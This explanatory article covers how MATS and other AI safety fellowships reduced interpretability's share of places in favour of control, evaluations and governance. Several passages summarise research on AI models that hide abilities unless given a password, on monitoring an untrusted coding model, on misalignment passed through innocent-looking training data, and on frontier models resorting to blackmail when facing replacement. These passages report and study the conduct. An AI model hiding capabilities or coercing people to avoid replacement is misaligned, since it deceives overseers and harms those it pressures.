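# How AI safety fellowships reduced interpretability's share of their places after 2024

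## How AI safety fellowships decide what newcomers work on

AI safety fellowships are short, paid training programs for people who want to do research on preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A newcomer works full time for about three months on a project under an experienced researcher, usually aiming to produce a paper or a report. Since 2024, several of these programs have planned to give a smaller share of their places to interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations instead of only its outputs. They have planned more room for work on testing, supervising and securing models, and on governing their use.

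The largest program is MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, with a second office in London. It now calls its participants fellows rather than scholars. The subjects they work on matter beyond the program. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (May 2024), Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues compared a cohort of about 60 fellows with a field of about 500 technical researchers, and warned that a program of that size could unintentionally shape the make-up of the whole field.

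MATS's next cohort runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027. Fellows receive a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical work and $8,000 for other work. They have an office, a meeting with their mentor at least once a week, and a research manager on staff who follows the project and helps when it stalls. They traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which roughly 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* announcement. A subject that a fellow picks up in the first weeks can therefore occupy them for a year.

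### The research areas that compete for places

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes between receiving a question and giving an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this work that tries to identify the specific mechanisms that produce the answer. For example, fellows at the AI company Anthropic developed a method of drawing "attribution graphs", which Anthropic says partially reveal the steps a model took internally to reach an output.

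Evaluations, or evals, test what a model can do or tends to do. RE-Bench, a project MATS lists for its Summer 2024 cohort, gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven research-engineering problems and compared their scores under different time limits. MATS counts evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behavior together in its figures.

A model organism is a model to which researchers deliberately give a known flaw, such as deceptiveness, so that they can study the flaw under controlled conditions. For one of the Winter 2023-24 papers that MATS lists, researchers trained models to hide particular abilities unless the user supplied a password. They wanted to know whether capability tests can be trusted, so the paper could equally count as evaluations work. Overlaps like this make it harder to count work by category.

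MATS uses the label "oversight and control" for research on supervising AI systems and limiting the harm that a misaligned system (one with goals its developers did not intend) could do. Oversight researchers study how people can check work that they would struggle to judge unaided. Control researchers assume that the model may be trying to get around its safeguards. In one Summer 2024 control project, a weaker but well-tested model monitored a stronger, untrusted model as it wrote code, and a protocol chose safer or riskier arrangements based on the stronger model's past behavior.

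Governance research concerns the rules and institutions that determine how companies and states build and use AI. MATS's *Policy and Governance* track covers regulatory design, international coordination and comparisons of existing regimes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* defines technical governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". One MATS group works on ways to verify that whoever controls a stock of AI chips is using it as an agreement requires.

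### From the funder to the fellow's project

A program can admit only as many fellows as it can pay for. When MATS prepared its Winter 2023-24 cohort, it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, and Rocket and colleagues estimate that the saving made room for about 18 more fellows in a cohort of 63. MATS still could not give its mentors as many fellows as they wanted. Rocket and colleagues also write that funding depends somewhat on how enthusiastic funders are about that round's mentors, so organizers have a reason to consider funders' preferences when choosing mentors.

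A shortage of mentors can limit a fellowship more than its budget does. Later in 2024, in the discussion under *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, an organizer wrote that too few mentors were available for any larger change of direction, while funding was not limiting the plans for that summer.

The organizers choose mentors before they choose fellows. Would-be mentors fill in a form, which the MATS Executive, the program's leadership, reviews. A mentor or group of mentors, together with the fellows they supervise, is called a "stream". Rocket and colleagues say that mentors are chosen first mainly because they consider mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects, but also because funding depends partly on the mentors.

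Mentors then pick their fellows. In Winter 2023-24, 429 people applied and 15% got in, but the acceptance rate ranged from 2.6% for the most selective mentor to 33% for the least selective. Some mentors ran their own elaborate trials. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, admitted 30 people to a month of remote training that ended in a two-week research sprint, then kept 10.

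The Summer 2026 cohort was the first for which MATS screened applicants centrally before mentors considered them, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis, hosted outside MATS's own website, of the program's application data. A companion analysis, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, counts 2,203 applications. Central screening, in which a language model graded applicants against written criteria, left 804 people for the mentors' streams to consider. The streams ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers.

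As long as the organizers decide separately how many places each stream has, a central filter affects who fills the interpretability places much more than how many there are. Its common score cannot suit all streams equally well, because they look for different skills. According to *MATS fellow selection*, interpretability streams gave heavy weight to mathematics and research skills, while control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills.

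The project comes last, and the mentor's agenda has largely fixed it by then. In Winter 2023-24 the most common arrangement was for mentors to "shape" their fellows' projects, though some assigned a topic outright or presented a list. The streams of autumn 2026 show about the same range:

- A stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow.
- Anthropic's researchers pitch projects in an opening session (fellows may pitch too), and fellows have about a week to try some out before they state their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor.
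- A biosecurity mentor offers "wide latitude", but still has to agree to the project.

In practice, newcomers therefore choose their subject when they apply, by picking from the streams the organizers have set up.

### Where an organizer can change the mix

An organizer has three ways to change what a cohort works on, and the most powerful is the choice of mentors. A program that admits no governance mentors will have almost no governance projects, however many applicants want them. One commenter on the 2024 retrospective, who works in AI policy, argued that the research interests of a MATS cohort depend on the program and its selection process, so the organizers should not treat them as a given. The commenter seems right that the program shapes those interests, but organizers can only admit mentors who are willing to come.

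The number of fellows per mentor matters nearly as much. In Winter 2023-24 the MATS Executive allocated places one at a time, according to how much it thought the next fellow would add under each mentor, up to the mentor's chosen maximum. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow could add more than an established mentor's eighth. Nanda's ten fellows made up about a sixth of that cohort, although he was one of about 20 mentors. A list of mentors is therefore a poor guide to what a cohort works on, and an organizer could cut interpretability's share substantially without dropping any interpretability mentors.

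Organizers can also create or remove tracks, the broad categories under which people apply. The Summer 2026 applicants chose among five: Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory, and Compute Infrastructure. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* now lists seven: Founding and Field-Building, Empirical, Policy and Governance, Biosecurity, Strategy and Forecasting, Theory, and Systems Security. A new track brings in applicants, such as biologists, who would not have seen a place for themselves before.

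Changing the tracks is an imprecise way to adjust interpretability's share of places. MATS puts interpretability in the Empirical track, the largest of the seven, together with evaluations, control, oversight and model organisms, because the track groups projects by method (running machine-learning experiments) and not by research question. Adding a biosecurity track may shrink the Empirical share of a cohort, but only the choice of mentors and the allocation of fellows can move places from interpretability to control.

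The mix can also change without any decision by the organizers, because mentors change their minds about what is worth doing. In 2026 MATS describes Nanda's approach as "pragmatic", meaning that his fellows may study a model's internals or simply read and edit the reasoning it writes before answering, whichever suits the problem. His stream is still called interpretability. Anthropic's stream is even harder to classify because it covers control, oversight, model organisms, model internals and security, and the balance depends on which projects its researchers propose and which of those the fellows prefer.

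### The other programs

Several other fellowships recruit from the same pool of newcomers:

- The Cambridge nonprofit ERA runs the ERA Fellowship, which covers both technical safety and governance.
- Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, runs the Astra Fellowship, which in early 2024 took place at the same time as the MATS winter cohort.
- Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which more than 200 people have spent four months each on the company's own research priorities since early 2025.
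- Pivotal Research runs the Pivotal fellowship, nine weeks of mentored work in London on technical safety, governance or the risks where AI meets biology.
- A small team of its own runs ARENA, a London course that teaches the engineering skills for safety research.
- Kairos, an organization that supports newcomers to AI safety, runs SPAR, which pairs part-time participants with mentors remotely.
- The London nonprofit Arcadia Impact runs LASR Labs, in which small teams write a paper under a supervisor.

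Unlike the other programs, which rely on mentors, ARENA has a curriculum, so its staff can change the mix of topics by rewriting the course. Anthropic funds and organizes its own program and employs the mentors, so most of the decisions about what fellows work on happen within one company.

### From the winter of 2023-24 to the autumn of 2026

The main events at MATS, whose cohorts are the best documented, ran as follows.

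- **January 8 to March 15, 2024.** The fifth cohort, Winter 2023-24, brings 63 fellows to the program.
- **May 2024.** In their retrospective the organizers announce that they will move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and support governance mentors.
- **Summer 2024.** The next cohort grows to about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, at least four of them in governance.
- **January 6 to March 14, 2025.** The Winter 2024-25 cohort does its research, on the dates in MATS's *Program Overview*.
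- **June to August 2026.** MATS plans its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and selects them through central review.
- **September 28, 2026.** The autumn cohort begins a ten-week program, the first with tracks for biosecurity and for founding new organizations.

People disagree about what caused the change that the organizers announced in 2024. One explanation is disappointment with sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features, which they hope humans can read. People also disagree about how much the funders, whose enthusiasm for particular mentors affects the budget, shaped the new mix of research areas.

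It is also unclear how much the cohorts changed. A program that plans to give interpretability a smaller share of its places may not do so. Even if it does, the number of interpretability fellows can rise if the program grows. Half of a cohort of 63 is about 32 fellows, while a third of a cohort of 120 is 40.

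## The organizers' case for a smaller interpretability share

MATS fellows from Winter 2023-24 presented their projects at a two-day symposium, and interpretability filled the first day. Interpretability featured in 52% of the talks, and mechanistic interpretability alone in 37%. In their May 2024 retrospective, Rocket and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented" and said that MATS would give it a smaller share of the next cohort. They wanted more work on evaluations, control and oversight. Separately, they promised more governance mentors, because MATS had focused on technical research "to the exclusion of governance".

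Rocket and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability over-represented without saying relative to what, and they did not claim that the research was going badly. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, who managed and edited the retrospective, gave figures for the plan in the discussion below it. That summer, interpretability would fall from 44% of fellows' research to 35%, while oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%. Evaluations and demonstrations would barely change, going from 18% to 17%, although the retrospective had listed evaluations first among the areas to expand. Nearly all of the share taken from interpretability would therefore go to oversight and control. Kidd said the figures reflected the "available mentor pool and research priorities".

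### The portfolio argument

The organizers' main reason for giving interpretability a smaller share comes from how they choose mentors. They want the group that will most reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Rocket and colleagues explain that they can't find this group by picking the candidates with the best individual scores, because a mentor's value depends on who else they choose. For example, a tenth mentor on a problem that nine others are already studying may add much less than one whose results those nine need.

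The organizers also do not know which research agendas will succeed, so they aim for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" that keeps the cohort's work useful if some agendas fail. Kidd made the same case in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that people in AI safety had too often backed only the agenda that looked best, and that many agendas depend on other people's work going well.

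When the organizers consider a prospective mentor, they ask, among other things, what that person would do without MATS and how supporting them would shape the wider field. A mentor who already has plenty of students from a university gains less from the program. The organizers also did not want a program as large as MATS to accidentally tilt the field toward one style of research.

In the podcast, Kidd compared MATS to a hedge fund, then said it was probably more like an index fund. The hedge fund comparison fits better. An index fund holds every company in proportion to its size, so its managers don't have to judge which companies are good. A fellowship run that way would divide its places in the same proportions as the existing field or its own applicant pool. In 2024, interpretability attracted the most interest from both applicants and prospective mentors. To give it a smaller share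 than that interest implied, the organizers had to judge which research was more valuable.

### How far one fellowship can steer the field

A cohort of 60 fellows equals 12% of a field of 500 technical researchers, which is large for one program but does little to change the make-up of the field. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of the 500 worked on interpretability and all 60 fellows then joined the field. If 44% of the fellows worked on interpretability, the field's interpretability share would rise from 30% to about 31.5%. If 35% did, it would rise to about 30.5%. The planned cut would therefore make a difference of about one percentage point, or five people.

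The difference grows with each cohort. After ten such cohorts, if nobody else joined or left the field, interpretability would have 38% of it in the first case and 33% in the second.

MATS has more influence over who enters the field than over the field as a whole. On The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd cited an estimate that the number of AI safety researchers grows by about 25% a year. In a field of 500 people, that is 125 more a year, and two MATS cohorts of 60 come to 120. But when the organizers asked the Winter 2023-24 fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, 24% said alignment research on their own and 13% said alignment research with a mentor, so more than a third might have been in the field anyway. Kidd also puts the share of past fellows with permanent work in AI safety at 80%. Allowing for both leaves about 60 people a year, or roughly half of the growth. Although some of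 them will have changed subject after the program, supplying that much of the field's growth gives MATS reason to worry about what it trains people to do.

This is a good argument against letting one subject dominate by accident, but it does not determine what interpretability's share should be. Suppose the value of having *n* people in a research area is *v* log *n*, where *v* measures the area's importance. Each additional person then adds about *v*/*n*, so the benefit of one more falls as the area fills up. People are best divided when an additional person would add the same amount in every area, which happens when each area's headcount is proportional to its *v*. Someone who thinks interpretability is as important as all the other areas combined should therefore give it half the people, which is consistent with MATS's recommendation to diversify.

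Justifying a cut from 44% to 35% therefore requires a further assumption. The organizers might have thought that interpretability was less important than its share implied, or that the rest of the field already had plenty of interpretability researchers, since *n* counts everyone working on the subject and not only MATS fellows. The retrospective contains no estimate of interpretability's importance or of the number of researchers working on it elsewhere.

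People close to MATS disagreed about how quickly returns diminish as more people join a research area. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) reported on MATS's interviews with employers and other senior figures. In the discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that if 100 people were already working on interpretability, they had probably done most of the easiest work. One of the authors agreed that returns diminish, but would have put the number a few orders of magnitude higher. The author thought safety teams had long backlogs of experiments and were short of people to manage the work.

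If that is right, crowding was a poor reason to shrink interpretability's share in 2024. The organizers' case would then rest on uncertainty about which agendas will work and on how much each agenda depends on the others. These are reasons not to neglect control or evaluations, but they don't count against interpretability in particular.

### Why control and evaluations were to grow

Kidd has given the reasons for favoring particular areas mostly in passing, while answering critics and interviewers. In the 2024 discussion he called AI control "a vital and growing component of my strategy portfolio" and told a critic that it had more support among leading technical researchers than the critic thought. He cited as a possible sign of this that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, had left his own research center for the US government's AI Safety Institute. A change of job is weak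 evidence for a research agenda. Kidd also said that he did not support control to the exclusion of other approaches.

Kidd gave a fuller reason on The Cognitive Revolution in 2026. He said most of the field's money and people now back a plan to build AI systems that speed up alignment research more than they speed up AI development in general, which he described as "getting AIs to do your homework". The plan requires getting useful work out of systems that researchers cannot fully trust, which is the problem control researchers study. Kidd acknowledged that many people think the plan cannot work because any system strong enough to help would already be dangerous. He thinks Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is evidence against this view, at least for software engineering, but he granted that alignment research may require a kind of judgment that such tools are nowhere near having.

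The same plan gave Kidd a reason to keep supporting slow, ambitious interpretability. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, asked him whether there was still a place for researchers who want to understand everything inside a model, or whether that would take too long. Kidd said there was "plenty of room". He argued that if AI systems can compress decades of research into a short period, people should start the long projects now so that the systems can continue them. By 2026, at least, he was not defending a smaller share by arguing that full understanding was out of reach.

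Kidd justified work on evaluations and model organisms by its effect on governments. He argued that these, along with demonstrations, are what convince policymakers to act, and that they also give a policy something tangible to work on. A law can require a company to run a particular test and report the result, but a law requiring the company to understand its model would be much harder to write. Labenz said Kidd's argument matched advice from Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, who had urged people in AI safety to make their concerns as concrete as possible.

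Rocket and colleagues had mentioned the idea before 2026, describing demonstrations of dangerous capabilities as work that some fellows did for policymakers. Kidd made his argument while explaining why MATS has so many more technical mentors than governance mentors, in reply to a question about whether governance would be MATS's main area of growth. He did not compare evaluations with interpretability, and he named no law or policy that had resulted from such a demonstration. His argument is a reason to include evaluations in a portfolio, but a much weaker reason to take their places from interpretability.

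#### Two demonstrations by Anthropic's fellows

The Anthropic Fellows Program has produced good examples of the kind of work Kidd had in mind. Anthropic says it creates model organisms to learn how alignment failures might arise before real ones occur.

In one project, fellows studied what they call subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student developed the same preference, even though the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, and rigorous filtering of the data did not prevent it.

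The effect occurred only when teacher and student shared the same base model, the model developers start from when they do further training. If the numbers contained an ordinary hidden message about owls, a student built on a different base should have been able to learn it too. It did not, which suggests that the trait travels through something the two models share internally.

The result also shows how a model organism could help rule-writers. A requirement to screen training data for harmful content might not catch a trait that passes through innocent-looking numbers. An inspector would at least know where to look if developers had to record which model generated the data.

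Another group of fellows tested 16 frontier models from several companies in a simulated corporate environment, where the models could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. When a model faced replacement, or its goals conflicted with the company's, it sometimes acted harmfully, and models from different developers resorted to blackmail. Anthropic lists this project under model organisms, although the fellows built a tempting situation rather than planting a flaw in the models. It would fit at least as well with evaluations and demonstrations under MATS's categories. Policymakers are likely to remember the blackmail, but the fellows designed the test to stress the models, so the result is evidence of what the models can do in such a situation, not of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

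### What employers told MATS

MATS interviewed employers twice, but neither set of published findings ranks the research areas by demand. A shortage of evaluators and a surplus of interpretability researchers would have given MATS a straightforward reason to change its mix of research areas.

The first round took place in the winter and spring of 2024, when the organizers were also planning the shift. Yams and colleagues report on 31 interviews, of 30 to 120 minutes each, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. They sorted researchers into three types:

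- "Connectors" turn theoretical ideas into new research agendas.
- "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from each one.
- "Amplifiers" know enough to do research but are most useful managing people and projects.

Safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted iterators, as did organizations with fewer than ten staff. Organizations with 10 to 30 staff put amplifiers first. Because an iterator can work on interpretability as easily as on control, these preferences do not favor either subject. MATS concluded that it should give more weight to iterators when selecting fellows.

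The clearest statement about a single research area came from a commenter on Anthropic's interpretability team, who wrote that the team's most important opening was for managers and that its recent work would have been impossible without research engineers. So in 2024 at least one leading interpretability team was trying to grow. One of the authors replied that fellows who had worked on evaluations, demonstrations, oversight or control could probably become strong research engineers. If that guess is right, a fellow could spend a program outside interpretability and still be useful to an interpretability team later.

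MATS held a second round of 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, and its report again describes kinds of people and skills. The only technical research specialty it singles out is language model evaluation, which it gives as an example of expertise that might get an outside candidate considered for a safety research job at a frontier AI company. Most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments. MATS adds that training people who can set new agendas may be worth more than training people to work on existing ones. That favors trying many approaches, but a new agenda could be in interpretability as easily as in control. MATS describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so a single mention of evaluations is weak evidence.

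### Twelve advisors and 87 would-be mentors

In the May 2024 retrospective, MATS also promised an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors. *MATS mentor selection* describes how this worked for the Winter 2024-25 cohort. Eighty-seven people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for 80. The organizers listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and used the 12 who were available. They came from safety nonprofits, the safety teams of AI companies, policy think-tanks and grantmaking organizations.

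The advisors rated applicants from 1 to 10. They could also recommend how many fellows each applicant should have, state how confident they were and declare conflicts of interest. Most advisors concentrated on applicants in their own field, and the median applicant had four ratings. The organizers generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or higher. They also took some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because they suspected their sample of advisors might be biased. They paid special attention to specialists' ratings in areas they considered neglected.

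The table shows what happened to applicants in each track. "Agency" covers research on how AI agents behave, interact and come to share values. The rates are calculated from MATS's counts, which add up to 86 applicants.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted as mentors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% |
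| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% |

Interpretability had the most mentor applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. Seven of its applicants were accepted, whereas the overall rate of 44% would have given ten or eleven. The numbers are small, though, and a random draw of 38 mentors from the 86 applicants would have included seven or fewer from interpretability about one time in fifteen.

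The allocation of fellows then partly offset the difference. The seven interpretability mentors received 18 fellows, or 2.6 each, the most of any track. Oversight and control mentors received 2.2 each.

#### The complaint about anonymous advisors

MATS said it was publishing the procedure so that funders and collaborators could trust it, but at first it did not name the advisors. One commenter replied that the summary statistics about the advisors were of little help, because an outsider could not judge the choices from how many had worked at a large AI company or were interested in control. The commenter wanted more detail or, ideally, names.

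MATS answered that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent. It compared the process to anonymous peer review, in which referees can be frank without fear of reprisals and the editors (here, the MATS team and its main funders) are accountable for the result. The commenter was not persuaded, and replied that peer review had not been anonymous for most of the history of science. As a compromise, the commenter proposed letting advisors choose whether to be named.

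MATS later did roughly that, and published ten of the twelve names. They include Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who both mentor in interpretability, and Buck Shlegeris, best known for his work on control. MATS also explained that it had disregarded advisors' ratings of themselves, so at least some advisors must have been applicants too. That rule removes the most obvious conflict, but those advisors still had an incentive to mark down rivals for the same 80 places. Readers could not check for this because MATS did not publish the ratings.

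#### A deliberate cut or the advisors' verdict

The low acceptance rate for interpretability could reflect the organizers' stated plan, or the advisors could have thought less of those applicants. Advisors from other fields are unlikely to have kept interpretability applicants out, because six of the twelve advisors worked on interpretability. That was as many as worked on control and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and more than worked on evaluations. Advisors mostly rated people in their own field, so many of the low ratings probably came from interpretability researchers.

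Low ratings could have several causes. A popular subject may attract more people who are not yet ready to mentor. Advisors may also have marked down good applicants because they thought the area already had enough people, in which case the ratings would themselves partly reflect a judgment about the balance between areas. MATS did not publish each track's average rating or the number of its mentors accepted with ratings between 5 and 7, either of which would help to separate these explanations.

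The organizers could apply their own preferences, because they chose the advisors and decided which of the middling applicants would add diversity. But on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd described the advisors' ratings as the "primary determination" of which tracks get places, with some picks for diversity and some minimum requirements. By then the committee had grown to between 20 and 40 people. His description may well be accurate for the later cohorts, but it cannot explain the first cut, because the advisory board was still only planned when Kidd announced in 2024 that interpretability would have 35% of the summer's research.

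## The case for moving further towards governance

Commenting on the May 2024 retrospective, Akash, who works in AI policy, argued that MATS was changing too slowly. Rocket and colleagues had promised at least two technical governance mentors for the coming summer. Akash wanted "many more", and wanted most of the program's places to go to governance.

The argument began with a survey that asked MATS fellows which employers they wanted at a career fair. They put Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the top. Akash suspected that most fellows would do more good at a government AI safety institute, an independent evaluator such as METR, or a new organization. MATS replied that most fellows were working on research agendas whose leading teams were at the three companies. Akash answered that people also choose those agendas because they want to work there, and that MATS had picked both the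 mentors and the fellows.

MATS's recruitment that winter supports Akash on this point. MATS said its ideal candidate had postgraduate-level experience of technical research in a subject such as computer science or physics, and knew as much about AI safety as someone who had finished a standard alignment course. It encouraged others to apply too, but a lawyer or an economist could reasonably have concluded that the program was not meant for them.

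Neel Nanda, who acknowledged his bias as a Google DeepMind employee, defended the fellows' preferences. He wrote that few places outside the large companies did mechanistic interpretability, and that the companies' safety teams were good places for early-career researchers to learn engineering. This explains why an interpretability fellow would want to work at Anthropic, but it doesn't address Akash's complaint that MATS had so many interpretability fellows.

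Akash then argued that governance is more neglected, because AI companies are popular employers and can pay far more than governments, so they need less help from a charity to find staff. This is plausible, but Akash gave no estimate of how many people either area had or needed. If low government pay causes the shortage, training more people will help only if some of them will accept that pay. Higher pay at companies doesn't immediately create more experienced safety researchers, so a training program could still be useful to them.

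### ERA as the counterexample

Akash cited the ERA Fellowship as evidence that a program can choose differently, saying that two thirds of its fellows would work on governance and technical governance projects. ERA's public call for that summer invited applicants for "AI safety and governance research" without giving a split, so the 2024 figure relies on Akash's statement.

ERA's later cohorts match it closely. The table counts the fellows under each track in ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* and *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*.

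| ERA cohort | Technical safety | Technical governance | AI governance | Both governance tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Winter 2026 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 17 of 26 (65%) |
| Summer 2026 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 of 24 (71%) |

The comparison with MATS slightly overstates ERA's focus on governance, because ERA uses "technical governance" broadly. In Summer 2026 the track included a test of whether models can keep secrets, a method for detecting that someone has trained a model not to refuse requests, a study of misalignment in groups of AI agents, and a critique of metrics for consistent behavior. MATS would probably count all four as technical safety research. Reclassifying these projects would leave 13 of ERA's 24 fellows (54%) in governance, still far above the 10% that Kidd gave for governance on The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026.

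In 2024, shortly before Akash wrote, ERA dropped biosecurity, climate change and nuclear war from its fellowship and kept only AI. An organizer cited the strength of AI research in Cambridge and the number of former AI fellows who had gone on to relevant careers. Two former research managers, one of whom had run ERA's AI governance work, doubted the second reason. One of them wrote that the AI fellows had been more senior on average and that more jobs had opened up in AI than in the other fields.

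ERA's example shows that organizers can change a program's subjects quickly when they want to. But ERA made its change based on where it could do well, and nobody in that exchange compared the value of governance with that of technical safety. Akash conceded that ERA's split might not be best for MATS.

ERA has since specialized in combining technical and policy work. It says it has "a distinctive focus on technical governance", and in *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* it keeps the same three tracks on the grounds that little effort has gone into training people who can work on both kinds of question. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, supported this with a grant of £1,876,458 for two ERA fellowship programs and a conference on technical AI governance, according to its *ERA AI Fellowships 2025*.

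### Whether MATS could find the mentors

Kidd replied to Akash that MATS had been trying to recruit governance mentors since its Winter 2022-23 program. Two researchers mentored that winter, but neither would take fellows beyond the initial training period. For Summer 2023 MATS approached seven people, some of them on Akash's recommendation, and one was interested. It tried again for Winter 2023-24 "with little success". For the next two programs it approached 25 people, asked them to pass the invitation on, and heard from seven more researchers who were interested.

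By the time of the exchange, MATS had confirmed four governance mentors for Summer 2024, or six counting two who worked mainly on which values AI systems should have. Akash, who had seen only the promise of at least two in the retrospective, was pleased to learn this.

MATS can reasonably be defended for not copying ERA that summer, because it had too few potential governance mentors. Giving governance two thirds of its 90 places would have meant 60 governance fellows. MATS had 40 mentors, each with a little over two fellows on average, so it would have needed about 27 mentors for governance. At that rate, the seven interested researchers could have taken about 16 fellows if all of them had mentored that summer.

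These reasons are a weaker defense of the earlier years. Kidd suggested two causes for the shortage of governance researchers, one of which was MATS itself. He wrote that they might stay away because the program had "alignment" in its name and close ties to Berkeley's rationalist and longtermist communities (roughly, people who prize careful reasoning about unusual ideas and people who give great weight to the distant future). Someone who hopes to advise a government may not want that association. MATS was considering how to support such people without requiring them to affiliate with those communities.

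The other cause he gave was that fellowships such as ERA's were already making good use of the available mentors. An organizer added that if ERA disappeared tomorrow, MATS would do its best to support many of ERA's governance mentors. If the supply of mentors is more or less fixed, as this implies, a larger governance program at MATS would mostly take mentors from ERA and other fellowships. Akash's proposal makes more sense if many governance researchers could mentor but currently don't. Knowing what the people who turned MATS down were doing instead would help to settle which is true, but nobody reported it.

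The shortage of governance mentors seems to have eased by Winter 2024-25, when MATS accepted fewer than half of the governance researchers who applied to mentor. MATS then needed a reason other than a lack of mentors to keep the area small.

### What the low ratings mean

Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that governance researchers had historically received relatively low ratings from the advisors who assess would-be mentors, even though those advisors included "many governance researchers". He thought governance research was harder to do well because it is harder to see what anyone could act on. He also thought there were many more promising technical directions.

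Simple prejudice against governance is less likely because governance specialists were involved, especially as advisors mostly rated people in their own field. In Winter 2024-25, governance's acceptance rate was also close to the overall rate and well above interpretability's. The organizers' picks for diversity could have raised governance's rate, and Kidd may have been referring to other rounds. But if a low acceptance rate showed that a field deserved few places, interpretability would have lost more places than governance.

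Low ratings could also come from disagreement. Kidd observed that people with a particular governance agenda see clear, actionable work within it. If they think much less of one another's agendas, their applicants will get mixed ratings, which the selection procedure penalizes. Someone rated 10, 9, 5 and 3 averages 6.75 and misses the usual cutoff of 7, while someone rated 7 by all four advisors gets in. A program that wants to bet on a range of approaches should be wary of this, because the first applicant may be the better choice.

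Weak applications may also have contributed. If governance researchers with good alternatives avoided MATS because of its reputation, those who applied would have been weaker on average than the field. Even if the advisors rated every applicant fairly, their ratings could then have been a poor guide to how much good governance research MATS could support. Ratings broken down by the advisor's own field would help separate these explanations, but MATS has published none.

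Kidd also argued that governance depends on technical work. If a serious incident led the public to demand regulation, lawmakers would need safety methods that were ready to use. Cheaper methods would also reduce what he called the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe, so companies under pressure would be more likely to adopt them. This is a good reason to have a technical program, but a weaker guide to how MATS should divide its places. If companies adopt safety methods only under pressure, somebody has to work out how to apply that pressure. By the organizers' reasoning about portfolios, a governance mentor could be worth more in a program that already has dozens of technical mentors.

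### The larger governance programs

Kidd's remaining reply in 2026 was that MATS had never needed to give governance extra weight, because in governance there had "always been a bigger fish". He named four organizations with fellowships in the area:

- GovAI, a research center on AI governance based in Britain.
- The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank.
- RAND, a much larger American research institute.
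- Horizon, which prepares people for careers in US policy.

At least two of these are still recruiting or hosting fellows. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* offers projects outside traditional research, and the previous summer's projects came from partners including the UK's AI Security Institute. Past fellows on that track have organized events and managed policy projects. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes a bioengineer moving into AI safety and governance, so IAPS is also taking some technically trained people whom MATS might want.

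Kidd's reply follows a rule that MATS applies to individual mentors, which is to give less priority to those whom others already serve well. But the other programs may not have room for everyone worth training, and Kidd gave no figure for how many good applicants they reject.

MATS had also drawn the opposite conclusion in 2024. Rocket and colleagues knew about the other governance fellowships when they wrote that the field would benefit from more mentorship programs and that MATS was "well-positioned to fill this gap". They thought technical governance suited MATS particularly well. Kidd's argument is stronger for conventional policy work than for technical governance, where already having engineers and evaluators is an obvious advantage.

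He also mentioned location, since the Bay Area is a center for technical work. Location matters for meeting officials, but less for mentoring. One of MATS's 2026 governance mentors lives in Washington and meets fellows remotely, according to the MATS page for the track.

### The governance tracks of 2026

MATS gave governance more prominence in its list of tracks for Summer 2026. Kidd explained on The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had replaced categories such as governance, evaluations and oversight with ones based on the kind of work and the kind of person who does it. Three of the five new tracks took in governance work:

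- Policy and Strategy was for turning technical research into something policymakers can act on.
- Technical Governance covered standards for evaluations and ways to enforce rules.
- Compute Infrastructure covered tracking where AI chips go and checking what they are running, along with physical security.

In the same interview, Kidd said governance's share of the program had barely changed in two years and might well stay at that level, though an applicant might have guessed that it was now half. At a constant 10% share, the growth from about 90 fellows in Summer 2024 to 120 in Summer 2026 would have added about three governance places.

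MATS had rearranged its tracks again by the autumn. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists a single Policy and Governance track and separate tracks for Strategy and Forecasting and for Systems Security. Technical governance and the governance of computing power had become streams within Policy and Governance.

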